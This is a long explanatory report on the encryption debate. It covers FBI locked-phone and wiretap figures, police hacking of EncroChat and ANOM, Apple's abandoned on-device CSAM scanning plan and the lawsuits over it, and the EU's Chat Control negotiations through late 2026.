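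### Counting locked phones and unreadable wiretaps

Individual cases could not show how common the problem was, so the FBI also gave a total. In January 2018 Wray said that in the previous fiscal year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search. The ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones while arguing for workarounds* quotes him as saying that each was "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat". NPR reported that the figure for the year before was 650.

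In May 2018 the FBI admitted that the new figure was wrong. A method introduced in April 2016 had drawn on three databases and counted some phones more than once. Stanford CIS (2018), a law school centre, cited a report in *Forbes* that a contractor had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. An internal estimate put the real number at about 1,200, less than a sixth of Wray's figure, which officials had been repeating for seven months.

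The FBI promised a corrected count. More than four years later it had not published one, according to a hostile Techdirt column, *FBI Director Chris Wray Still Won’t Shut The Fuck Up* (2022). Wray was still telling Congress that the problem was growing. Even 1,200 locked phones would be a real difficulty, since a judge had authorised or the law allowed a search of each one. But the count does not show how many of those investigations failed and how many succeeded with other evidence.

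The courts keep a better record of wiretaps. Every year prosecutors must report how many wiretaps encountered encryption and how many they could not read. The table combines state and federal figures.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Police could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 4 |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

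The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) treated the 2015 wiretap figures as a refutation of the FBI, which was fair at the time. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder noted a sharp rise in encrypted wiretaps by 2020. By 2025, police were meeting encryption they could not break in 28 per cent of authorised wiretaps, up from 0.1 per cent ten years earlier, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Comey's forecast was largely right about data in motion.

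The figures probably understate the change. In 2015 Hess complained that they omitted cases in which agents expected encryption and so never pursued a wiretap, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). A Justice Department official could not say how often this happened, and nobody can check it from the courts' reports. Those reports do show that the annual number of wiretaps fell by 2,413 between 2015 and 2025, with drug cases accounting for 2,405 of that fall. This could be because dealers moved to encrypted apps and detectives stopped bothering with wiretaps, or because police changed their priorities. The Drug Enforcement Administration blamed the latest drop on the end of a backlog.

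U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) explains that the totals also exclude foreign-intelligence wiretaps. Nor do the totals cover phones that police have seized. In 2025 judges reported 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors sent in no data. JD Supra quotes a 2021 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which suggested that every county prosecutor might interpret the reporting form differently.

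A wiretap that encounters encryption can still produce useful information, because the suspect may also make ordinary calls. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. The California Department of Justice also credits wiretaps with helping to free victims of human trafficking, the sort of example Comey could not find in 2014.

### From terrorists to children

In 2015 the FBI's main example was the Islamic State, which Comey said found recruits on Twitter and then moved them to encrypted apps. The Intercept (2015) quoted Amie Stepanovich of the digital-rights group Access, who thought the FBI had started citing terrorism because Congress had not accepted its earlier arguments.

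The emphasis changed again in 2019. In a July speech on encryption, Attorney General William Barr's most striking example was a Mexican drug cartel that planned the murders of police officers in a WhatsApp group. On 4 October, the day the Justice Department held a conference on encryption and child exploitation, Barr, the British home secretary, the Australian home affairs minister and the acting US secretary of homeland security published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. They asked Facebook not to go ahead with its plan to extend end-to-end encryption to all its messaging services unless it could keep users as safe as before and give the police access to messages.

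They had good reason to focus on children. American companies must report any CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a charity that passes reports to police forces around the world. In 2018 Facebook sent 16.8 million of the 18.4 million reports. The letter warned that encryption would eliminate 70 per cent of Facebook's reports, or 12 million a year, citing NCMEC's estimate.

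The letter also described a girl whose abuser had demanded sexual images of her. Facebook detected an exchange between them and reported it, and investigators learned that the man had abused her hundreds of times over four years, starting when she was 11. He went to prison for 18 years. This was a much stronger case than Comey's five, because Facebook found the crime by reading messages that end-to-end encryption would have hidden from it, and nobody else seems to have reported the man.

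The 12 million figure is harder to interpret because it counts reports, not children or offenders. Facebook examined its reports from October and November 2020 and found that more than 90 per cent of the content was identical or very similar to material it had already reported. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the content. A more useful figure in the letter came from Britain's National Crime Agency, which estimated that Facebook's reports had led to more than 2,500 arrests in Britain in a year and to the safeguarding of almost 3,000 children. If encryption also reduced those results by 70 per cent, about 2,000 fewer children a year would be protected. This is a rough estimate, since police would find some of them in other ways and the lost reports might be more or less useful than the rest. The loss would still be large, and some opponents of the letter should have taken it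 more seriously.

Police access would not have prevented this loss, because nobody seems to have suspected the man until Facebook's scanning found him. The letter combined requests for continued scanning and for access under a warrant, but the evidence about children supported only the request for scanning.

Facebook refused, but its parent company, Meta, began encrypting personal messages on Messenger by default only in December 2023. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the drop came from a new practice of combining reports about the same viral image. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, which would still be a fall of about 7 million, and it named Meta's encryption as one cause. The warning was therefore right about the direction of the change, though the number of children affected remains unknown.

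### EncroChat and Operation Trojan Shield

Meanwhile police had found another way to read encrypted messages, by attacking the phone networks that criminals used. EncroChat sold modified Android phones for about £1,500 per six months, with a code that wiped everything on the phone. French police found its servers in France. In the spring of 2020, they worked with Dutch police to send the handsets malicious software that copied the messages stored there. The police did not have to break the encryption, because the messages were readable on the phones. This went on for about ten weeks, until the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

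By June 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and almost €900 million in seized or frozen assets. The British police said the messages had helped them avert more than 200 threats to life.

The FBI went further and supplied the phones. In 2018 it shut down Phantom Secure, a similar company, and recruited an informant who was developing a replacement called ANOM. The informant sold the phones to criminals through trusted distributors. Each phone secretly attached to every message a key that let the police decrypt a copy. This was the kind of exceptional access that Clipper had offered openly. The operation, Trojan Shield, distributed more than 12,000 phones in over 100 countries and collected 27 million messages. When police ended it in June 2021, they announced more than 800 arrests and the seizure of over eight tonnes of cocaine.

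These results are far larger than anything the FBI could have expected from Farook's phone, but defence lawyers and civil-liberties groups raised substantial objections. The French police hacked the whole EncroChat network of about 60,000 users without separate evidence against each. They also classified the method as a defence secret, so defendants could not fully test how the police had obtained the messages. British law generally bars intercepted communications from criminal trials, but the Court of Appeal admitted these messages in 2021, ruling that the police had taken them from storage in the phones rather than intercepting them in transmission. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to decisively influence the verdict.

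Trojan Shield raised different problems, because the police spent more than a year helping to run a company that served organised crime and had to let some offences go ahead to keep the operation secret. The FBI did not itself read messages from users in the United States, where the constitution limits searches, and it obtained the other messages through a third country whose courts had authorised copying them. In Australia, defendants argued that the police had intercepted messages illegally, and in 2025 parliament passed a law confirming that the collection was lawful.

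Hacking has also worked against child abusers. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a hidden website for sharing CSAM, and ran it from its own server for 13 days while sending software to visitors' computers to reveal their IP addresses. By 2017 the bureau reported about 900 arrests worldwide and the identification or rescue of some 350 children. But the FBI had let people trade abuse images on the site while it ran it, and several judges ruled that the single warrant behind the operation was invalid, though most appeals courts allowed the evidence.

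All these operations started from a place where offenders gathered, such as a website or a phone network that few honest people used. The man in Barr's letter used Facebook, along with more than two billion other people, and the police had no criminal network to enter.

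## How does scanning on the user's device work, and why did Apple drop its plan?

Facebook scanned messages on its own servers, which end-to-end encryption would prevent. Client-side scanning checks the content on the user's phone, where it is still readable. In August 2021 Apple announced the first plan to do this on a very large scale, for photos that people were about to upload to its iCloud storage service.

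Apple could read most of its customers' iCloud photos at the time, so it could have scanned them on its servers as other companies did. It chose a more complicated method because it wanted to learn nothing about any photo that was not known CSAM.

### Apple's plan, step by step

Apple's plan relied on hashes, which are short strings of digits that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole string, so comparing hashes finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. The engineer Eric Rescorla's blog, Educated Guesswork, repeats Apple's example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which should have the same hash. Two different pictures should almost never share a hash, but if they do, the system treats them as the same picture.

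Apple (2021) set out the process in a security review:

1. Child-safety organisations supply hashes of confirmed abuse images. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations, under different governments, have both submitted. It encrypts this list and builds it into the operating system, so every iPhone carries the same one.
2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash with a program called NeuralHash and compares it with the encrypted list. The encryption hides the result even from the phone.
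3. The phone uploads a "safety voucher" with the photo. The voucher contains the hidden result and a locked, low-resolution copy of the picture.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only when an account reaches a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Below that they cannot even count the matches, because phones also send dummy vouchers.
5. The servers check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash.
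6. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show CSAM, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

Anyone who turned off iCloud Photos avoided the whole process.

The lock in step 4 resembled Clipper's divided key, except that the key had a great many parts and any 30 or so were enough to open it. In a simple version of the method, someone chooses a secret number, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, and hands out points on the line. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and reveal the secret. A more complicated curve needs more points. Each matching photo gave Apple's servers one more point.

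### What the threshold did to the error rate

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher. If an innocent user has N photos and each has a probability p of matching by mistake, the expected number of false matches is λ = N × p. If the errors are independent, so that one false match does not make another more likely, the chance of at least t false matches is roughly λᵗ ÷ t! when λ is small, where t! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × t.

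For a user with 100,000 photos, λ is 0.1, which gives these results:

| Matches needed | Chance that an innocent account reaches that number |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 1 in 210 |
| 3 | about 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | about 1 in 4 trillion |
| 30 | about 1 in 3 × 10⁶² |

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. A threshold of eight matches would have kept that promise for this user, but Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 30 keeps the promise even for a library of five million photos.

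Real photo libraries do not fit the assumption of independence well. People take several shots of the same scene, and a perceptual hash is designed to treat near-identical pictures alike, so if one shot matches by accident, its neighbours probably will too. As an extreme, invented example, suppose the 100,000 photos are 2,500 bursts of 40 almost identical frames, each burst matches as a whole or not at all, and the system counts every frame. The chance of reaching 30 false matches is then the chance that any burst matches, about 1 in 400. Three false matches are too few to show how often errors come in clusters.

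Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, which seem more likely than holiday photos to be mistaken for abuse images, and got no false matches. But zero errors in 500,000 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about six in a million, which is higher than Apple assumed. The later checks, by the second hash and by a person, were therefore more important than the one-in-a-trillion figure suggests.

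The threshold also had a price for victims. Someone with 20 known abuse images in iCloud would never have come to Apple's attention.

### Known images and new ones

Apple's system could find only known CSAM. Finding new CSAM takes a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on examples. Classifiers make far more mistakes, and because most pictures are innocent, they would flag many innocent ones.

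To take invented figures, suppose people send one billion images a day through a service and 1,000 of them are illegal. Suppose also that a classifier and a hash matcher each catch 90 per cent of the illegal images, but the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent images and the hash matcher wrongly flags one in a billion. The classifier would then wrongly flag about one million images a day, and the hash matcher about one.

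| | Classifier | Hash matching |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images flagged each day | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent images flagged each day | about 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| Chance that a flagged image is illegal | about 1 in 1,100 | over 99 per cent |

The classifier labels 99.9 per cent of innocent images correctly, but innocent images outnumber illegal ones by a million to one, so almost everything it flags is innocent. People would have to look at a million private pictures a day to find 900 illegal ones. Filters on AI models have the same problem whenever harmful requests are rare.

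The comparison favors hash matching because it assumes all 1,000 illegal images are already on the list. If 600 were new, the matcher would find about 360. A company can also set a classifier to flag fewer images, which reduces false positives but misses more abuse.

Real matching tools can produce fewer false matches than the invented one. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) gives a false-positive rate of about one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the Microsoft program that many companies use on their servers. Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for codebreaking at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The figure comes from private tests in which nobody tried to fool the program. At a billion images a day, it would mean one false flag every 50 days. NeuralHash, at the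 rate Apple measured, would produce about 30 a day without a threshold.

Some opponents of scanning suggest that companies could find offenders from their behaviour instead, for example by looking for adult accounts that contact many children and are often rejected. Levy and Robinson doubted that this would work well. They examined Facebook's published system for finding spammers and fake accounts, which caught half of these accounts. About 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged were correctly identified. But spammers and fake accounts made up about 5 per cent of all accounts, and the figures imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly 0.14 per cent of good accounts. If only one account in 10,000 belonged to a child abuser (another invented figure), a system with the same detection and error rates would be right for only about 3.5 per cent of the accounts it flagged. The police would also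 have no image or message to show a judge, and Levy and Robinson thought such a tip would rarely justify a search or an arrest.

### The objections and the British reply

Fourteen security researchers, including Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and Schneier, set out the case against on-device scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), two months after Apple's announcement. Their main objection was that the scanning could be expanded beyond its original purpose. They feared that the list could be changed, and that a software update could extend the search from photos awaiting upload to everything on the phone. They pointed out that EU officials already wanted scanning to cover terrorism and organised crime. China's Green Dam software, which the government ordered installed on new computers in 2009, was supposed to be a pornography filter but also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported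 them to the authorities.

Green Dam is weak evidence for scope creep, because an authoritarian government seems to have wanted to search for political content from the start. Apple's own record is more relevant. Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple had promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of image to the list, but these cases gave people reason to doubt that it could always keep that promise.

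Levy and Robinson thought the risk of someone secretly expanding the list was "relatively simple to fix". They suggested that child-protection charities agree on a single list and publish its fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone adds or removes an entry. Searches would fail if the list did not match the fingerprint, and auditors could inspect the images in private. This would make secret changes much harder, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering a second list. Levy and Robinson accepted that the legal and political problems were probably harder than the technical ones.

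Users also cannot check what their phones are looking for, because nobody can publish abuse images. Publishing the hashes would be risky too, since the researcher Neal Krawetz had shown how to turn a PhotoDNA hash back into a tiny grey picture in which a victim's face might be recognisable. NeuralHash's shorter hashes seem to reveal much less. Apple's answer was its rule that organisations under two different governments must submit the same image, but Abelson and colleagues noted that governments such as Russia and Belarus could co-operate.

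They also described a trick that an audit might miss. Someone could alter a real abuse image until its hash matched that of a photograph of the Tiananmen protests, then have a charity add the altered image to its list. An auditor would find only abuse images on the list, but phones would flag the protest photograph. Levy and Robinson relied on human review to stop such attacks, because the company, NCMEC and the national police would each look at a report before anyone acted on it. Honest reviewers would protect the photograph's owner, but a government that controlled the reviewers could use the reports to find out who kept such pictures.

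Levy and Robinson partly conceded one objection, that offenders could evade scanning. Abelson and colleagues cited an experiment in which almost invisible changes let 99.9 per cent of the images tested escape a perceptual hash. Looser matching would catch the altered images but flag too many innocent ones for anyone to review. Levy and Robinson agreed that offenders who trade images with each other might tamper with their apps, but replied that scanning was also meant for less committed offenders, much as supporters of Clipper had hoped to catch careless criminals. They knew of no real attack on perceptual hashing in more than a decade of widespread use.

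Their better reply concerned grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The software would then run on the child's phone, and the child is unlikely to disable it. A small language model could detect that a conversation was becoming dangerous, warn the child and suggest reporting it. That might have helped the girl in the opening example, although Levy and Robinson admitted that many children do not report abuse. But this argument does not defend Apple's system, which would have looked for collections of known images on the phones of the people who had collected them, and who had strong reasons to evade it.

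Apple had announced something like the British idea on the same day. A feature in its Messages app would warn children who were about to send or open a nude picture, without reporting anything to Apple. If a child under 13 went ahead anyway, the parents could receive a notice. Abelson and colleagues worried that such notices could reveal to parents that a child was gay. Apple released the warnings in December 2021 without the notices.

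An early version of NeuralHash was already in the iPhone's software, and researchers extracted it in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, other people had made pictures with the same hash as a chosen image and released a toolkit for making more. A malicious person could use such pictures to push an innocent person's account over the threshold, and protesters could use them to overwhelm Apple's reviewers. Accidental matches were much rarer. Researchers found two pairs in a database of 14 million images.

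Apple had anticipated deliberate collisions. It kept the second hash on its servers to reject them, and a reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. Levy and Robinson added that an attacker could send somebody real abuse images, a danger that exists wherever companies scan. The collisions showed that the one-in-a-trillion figure applied to accidents and not to attacks. They did not show that Apple would report innocent people, but users had to trust a secret program and Apple's staff to protect them from attacks.

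These technical disputes reflected a disagreement about searching people whom nobody suspects. Abelson and colleagues compared on-device scanning to intercepting everyone's messages in bulk, and said that antivirus software differs because it works for the owner of the device. Levy and Robinson answered that some fraud-detection software already incriminates the owner, and that users gain from not receiving abuse images. They cited a survey by ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. More than 75 per cent of 9,410 adults in eight European countries thought that detecting abuse on a platform was at least as important as their own privacy. The question was general, so the answers do not show how people would feel about having their own phones searched.

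Neither side could say how many children Apple's plan would have protected. Abelson and colleagues asked the authorities to publish how many reports led to prosecutions and convictions. Levy and Robinson gave some figures for 2021, when NCMEC received 29.4 million reports worldwide and sent 102,842 to Britain's National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 to local police. The police arrested or formally interviewed more than 6,500 people for child abuse offences that year and safeguarded more than 8,700 children, but Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these results came from companies' reports. Most of those reports also came from scanning on servers, without the 30-match threshold in Apple's plan.

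### Why Apple gave up

Apple postponed the plan within weeks of announcing it. In December 2022 it abandoned the plan and introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos and backups. It told *Wired* that companies could protect children without combing through personal data, and that it would put more effort into the warnings in Messages. In August 2023 it explained its decision more fully to Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to scan iCloud. It wrote that scanning everyone's private files would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

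These were the critics' arguments, and Apple had claimed in its 2021 review that it had dealt with them. Apple now argued that nobody should build such a scanner, even a well-designed one. It did not say that its matching had proved inaccurate.

The arguments are stronger for customers who turn on the new encryption than for everybody else. Apple can still read the iCloud photos of customers who do not turn it on, and could compare them on its own servers with NCMEC's list, without putting any new software on a phone. Scope creep would still be a risk, as it is for every company that scans. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports of suspected CSAM, while Google sent about 1.47 million.

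### The suits over the abandoned plan

In 2024 two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in a federal court in California. They said images of their abuse as children were still circulating on iCloud, and that Apple's failure to use any tool to detect known abuse images was a defect in the product. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), reported that they hoped to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion. It also reported that Apple told the court it had abandoned NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy.

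Amy and Jessica are sympathetic cases, and the measure they asked for fits their situation unusually well. Images that have circulated for years are the most likely to be on NCMEC's list, so hash matching could find them. Matching would not undo the original abuse, but each new copy harms the victims further, and a match could help get the copy removed and identify the person who had it.

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July 2026 without deciding whether scanning would have worked or how it would have affected other users. She relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. According to *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* on Eric Goldman's blog, she reasoned that any tool for finding CSAM has to examine users' content, so choosing whether to use one is a publisher's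 decision. The plaintiffs cited internal Apple messages to show that the company knew about the problem, but that knowledge made no difference under Section 230.

Judge Wise was unhappy with the outcome. She called the victims "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and wrote that they "deserve better." She noted that no law requires companies to look for CSAM and that only lawmakers could change that. Goldman, a law professor, objected that the opinion mentioned encryption only twice and gave too little attention to the loss of privacy for millions of people. Goldman argued that compulsory scanning would open a new way in for criminals and for governments that want to control their citizens.

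A law requiring companies to scan, which Judge Wise suggested and the European Commission had already proposed for Europe, could make some abusers harder to convict in the United States. The Constitution restricts searches by the government, but a company that chooses to scan is usually free to do so and to report what it finds. If Congress ordered the scanning, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant. If judges agreed, they might exclude the evidence.

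The dismissal prevents Amy and Jessica from filing the same claims again. Their lawyers told reporters they were evaluating their options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), and Goldman expected the case to go to the federal appeals court.

West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple under consumer-protection law in February 2026, in what the state called the first such case by a government body. The state says Apple's business practices and product design shield CSAM from detection. In July a federal judge sent the case back to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). Judge Wise's ruling does not bind those courts, though Apple can raise Section 230 there too.

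## What has Europe's dispute over message scanning shown?

Judge Wise thought only lawmakers could make companies look for abuse images. European lawmakers have argued over such a duty since May 2022, when the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse. Opponents call it "Chat Control".

### How a duty to scan became permission to scan

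Under the proposal, messaging and storage companies would have to assess the risk of offenders misusing their services and try to reduce it. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would require the company to search its users' messages for known CSAM, new CSAM or grooming, whether or not anyone suspected those users. An order could last two years for images and one year for grooming. The Commission made no exception for end-to-end encryption, so an app such as Signal would have had to check messages on people's phones.

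The European Parliament adopted a much narrower version in November 2023. It wanted a judge to approve each order, and it allowed orders only as a last resort, for a limited time, and against users or groups there was reason to suspect. It exempted end-to-end encrypted messages.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took two more years to agree on a position. In July 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council, proposed limiting compulsory scanning to images and web links, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Germany opposed scanning people without suspicion, and Denmark dropped the compulsory scanning. According to a leaked German cable, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), the Commission thanked the ambassadors who had tried for a better outcome and argued that the police often depend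 on images and films shared online.

On 26 November the Council of the EU agreed that companies could choose to scan unencrypted messages but that nobody could order them to. Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and the Netherlands did not support the text, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. In statements the Council published, the Dutch government called the end of compulsory detection "a major step forward", while Italy objected to searching for "completely unknown" images or scanning chats for grooming.

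By the time the three EU institutions began negotiating in December 2025, the Parliament was the one defending compulsory scanning orders, though only against suspects. The governments wanted scanning to be voluntary but allowed on everyone's messages.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, late 2026 | Most governments, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | A court or independent authority | A judge | The company |
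| Whose messages | Everyone on the service, or on the part the order covers | Specific users | Potentially everyone on the service |
| What the company looks for | Known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming | Known CSAM | At least known and new CSAM, and for many governments grooming too |
| Encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Provisionally excluded |

The Parliament's model and the governments' model each have a weakness. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported from leaked documents that the governments doubt the Parliament's orders would be much use in practice, because police who already suspect someone can demand that person's data from the company and examine it themselves. The objection is sound, since the man in Barr's letter, whom Facebook caught, would have escaped a system that looked only at suspects. But the governments' model catches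 such men by searching everyone's messages, which the Council's own legal service considers unlawful even when companies do it voluntarily.

### The months without a law

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU privacy law, protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need an exception to scan them. The directive has covered internet messaging since December 2020, when Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe. NCMEC counted 58 per cent fewer reports from the EU over the next 18 weeks. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception, which it later extended until 3 April 2026.

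The Commission proposed a two-year extension. On 26 March 2026, the Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Child-protection groups objected strongly. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) began, "Europe is switching its detection of child sexual abuse online off," and cited a letter from more than 245 organisations. Two days before the vote, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and helps get them removed, had warned that the EU had "effectively given the green light" to sharing AI-made abuse images (IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026)).

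Meister reported that the large companies kept scanning although it was now illegal, and Google publicly reaffirmed its commitment to child safety. In June, Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, and concluded that the end of the law had made no difference. That may be slightly too strong, because the office received about 17,000 a month in 2024, so the number may have fallen. But reports to the German police certainly continued, and the groups that forecast an end to detection were wrong.

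Their mistake does not show that scanning is useless, because companies kept scanning after the legal basis lapsed in 2026. A better test of stopping came in 2020 and 2021, when Facebook obeyed the law and stopped scanning, and reports fell by more than half. Nobody knows how many children were harmed as a result. The steady German figures that some opponents of scanning cite also depend on companies having broken the privacy rules those opponents want to uphold.

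The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then brought the exception back under a procedure in which the governments' text becomes law unless a majority of all members votes against it. In July, 314 members voted against the rules and 276 voted for them, but opponents needed 361 votes to stop them, so the rules passed. This was lawful, but it was a poor way to settle a question about the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Final adoption came on 23 July, with an exemption for encrypted services (CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026)). The rules run until 3 April 2028.

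The exception that the EU passed as a stopgap in 2021 will by then have lasted almost seven years, and most governments want to make it permanent. Critics of scanning usually predict that it will spread to other kinds of crime. Italy's government shares that fear, according to Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party and one of the regulation's best-known opponents. So far the main extension has been in time, and the scope has narrowed, since the 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages and the 2026 rules do not.

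### What the police did with the reports

The German police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 99,375 (48 per cent) irrelevant under German criminal law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained figures for 2020 from the Irish police. Of 4,192 reports, 852 (20 per cent) contained CSAM and 471 (11 per cent) definitely did not. Some of the 471 were pictures of children playing on a beach. Levy and Robinson's figures showed that Britain's National Crime Agency passed about one report in five to local forces.

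Not every unusable report is a false alarm, though opponents often describe them that way. Some concern images that an American company must report but German law tolerates, such as ones teenagers make of themselves and keep between themselves by consent. Others concern real abuse but don't include enough information to trace anybody. An official still had to open each report, and in cases about lawful images, that meant looking at a teenager's private pictures. The German figures also include about 106,000 reports in one year that did concern possible crimes, a large number even if many were copies of the same material.

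A false report can do lasting damage. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as new CSAM, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, and he lost years of e-mails and photographs. Hash matching would almost certainly not have flagged the pictures.

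The totals do not separate known images from new ones or from suspected grooming, the distinction the negotiators are arguing about. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the news site anoni.net, cites a campaigner from the German group Digitale Gesellschaft who says the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate. An earlier evaluation, in 2023, also gave no clear answer, because companies and governments counted in different ways and some sent in little or no data.

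The negotiators plan to finish the permanent version of the law in December 2026, before better figures on scanning are available. Companies that scan under the interim rules must publish their hits, error rates and false positives from February 2027, and the Commission's full evaluation is due in February 2028, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), on a Swedish blog that opposes the law. The negotiators could wait, since the interim rules last until April 2028.

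The examples offered in the negotiations are weak evidence for searching private messages. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 child abuse videos on TikTok. If those organisations could find them, the videos were probably on public or nearly public pages. Scanning public content is much less controversial, and even the Council's lawyers see no problem with companies doing it voluntarily. The videos show that TikTok was failing to remove terrible material, which is a good reason to make it search its own site.

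### Campaigners, scientists and survivors

The child-protection groups' strongest argument is for detecting known images. In November 2025 the IWF described the technology for matching them as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. Its list holds over three million hashes of confirmed images. Eurochild, a European network of children's organisations, quoted a coalition that wants a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. The IWF's evidence about matching does not apply to detecting grooming. ECLAG, a coalition of child-rights groups, campaigned for the exception together with DOT Europe, a trade association of internet companies (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2026). The companies wanted legal protection for what they were already doing, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

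Scientists have written several open letters opposing scanning. Nearly 500 from 34 countries signed one in September 2025. Its central claim, as quoted by the security engineer Alec Muffett, is that it is "simply not feasible" for any filter to detect known and new CSAM accurately among hundreds of millions of users. The claim is well founded for new material and grooming, but too sweeping for known images, except as a warning about offenders who alter their files to avoid a match.

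In November 2025, 18 researchers welcomed the end of compulsory on-device scanning but also opposed the voluntary kind, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. They argued that on-device detection had "no proven benefit" and "enormous" potential for harm (TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts*). The benefit is indeed unproven, but much of the reason is poor record-keeping, which also makes the harm hard to prove. Nearly 600 scientists signed a further letter before the ambassadors met in December 2026 (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

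Abuse survivors have argued on both sides. The Brave Movement, a network led by survivors and funded by the Oak Foundation, a charity, has campaigned for the regulation. Its members argue that each image left online continues the abuse, as Amy and Jessica told the court in California. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner and a survivor of childhood abuse, opposes scanning because survivors need confidential messages to find support and report their abuse. The GEC Steering Committee, which represents a coalition of organisations that defend encryption, also said the original proposal would have endangered survivors, among others.

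The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Matching known images in unencrypted storage would help people like Amy and Jessica without opening the encrypted conversations Hanff wants to protect. Hanff's argument is stronger against scanning ordinary text for signs of grooming, because a survivor describing abuse to a friend may use much the same words as an abuser.

### What remains in dispute

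In the sixth round of talks, on 29 September 2026, negotiators agreed on the tasks of a new EU centre against child sexual abuse but not on the rules for private messages. Four questions were still open at the end of November.

The first two concern what companies may look for. According to a diplomatic cable of 18 November from Germany's mission in Brussels, summarised by anoni.net, at least nine governments favoured searching for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. Several others would allow searches for known and new CSAM but not grooming, and some would allow only searches for known CSAM. France and Hungary said they would not give up searches for grooming. The Parliament accepts searches for known material only.

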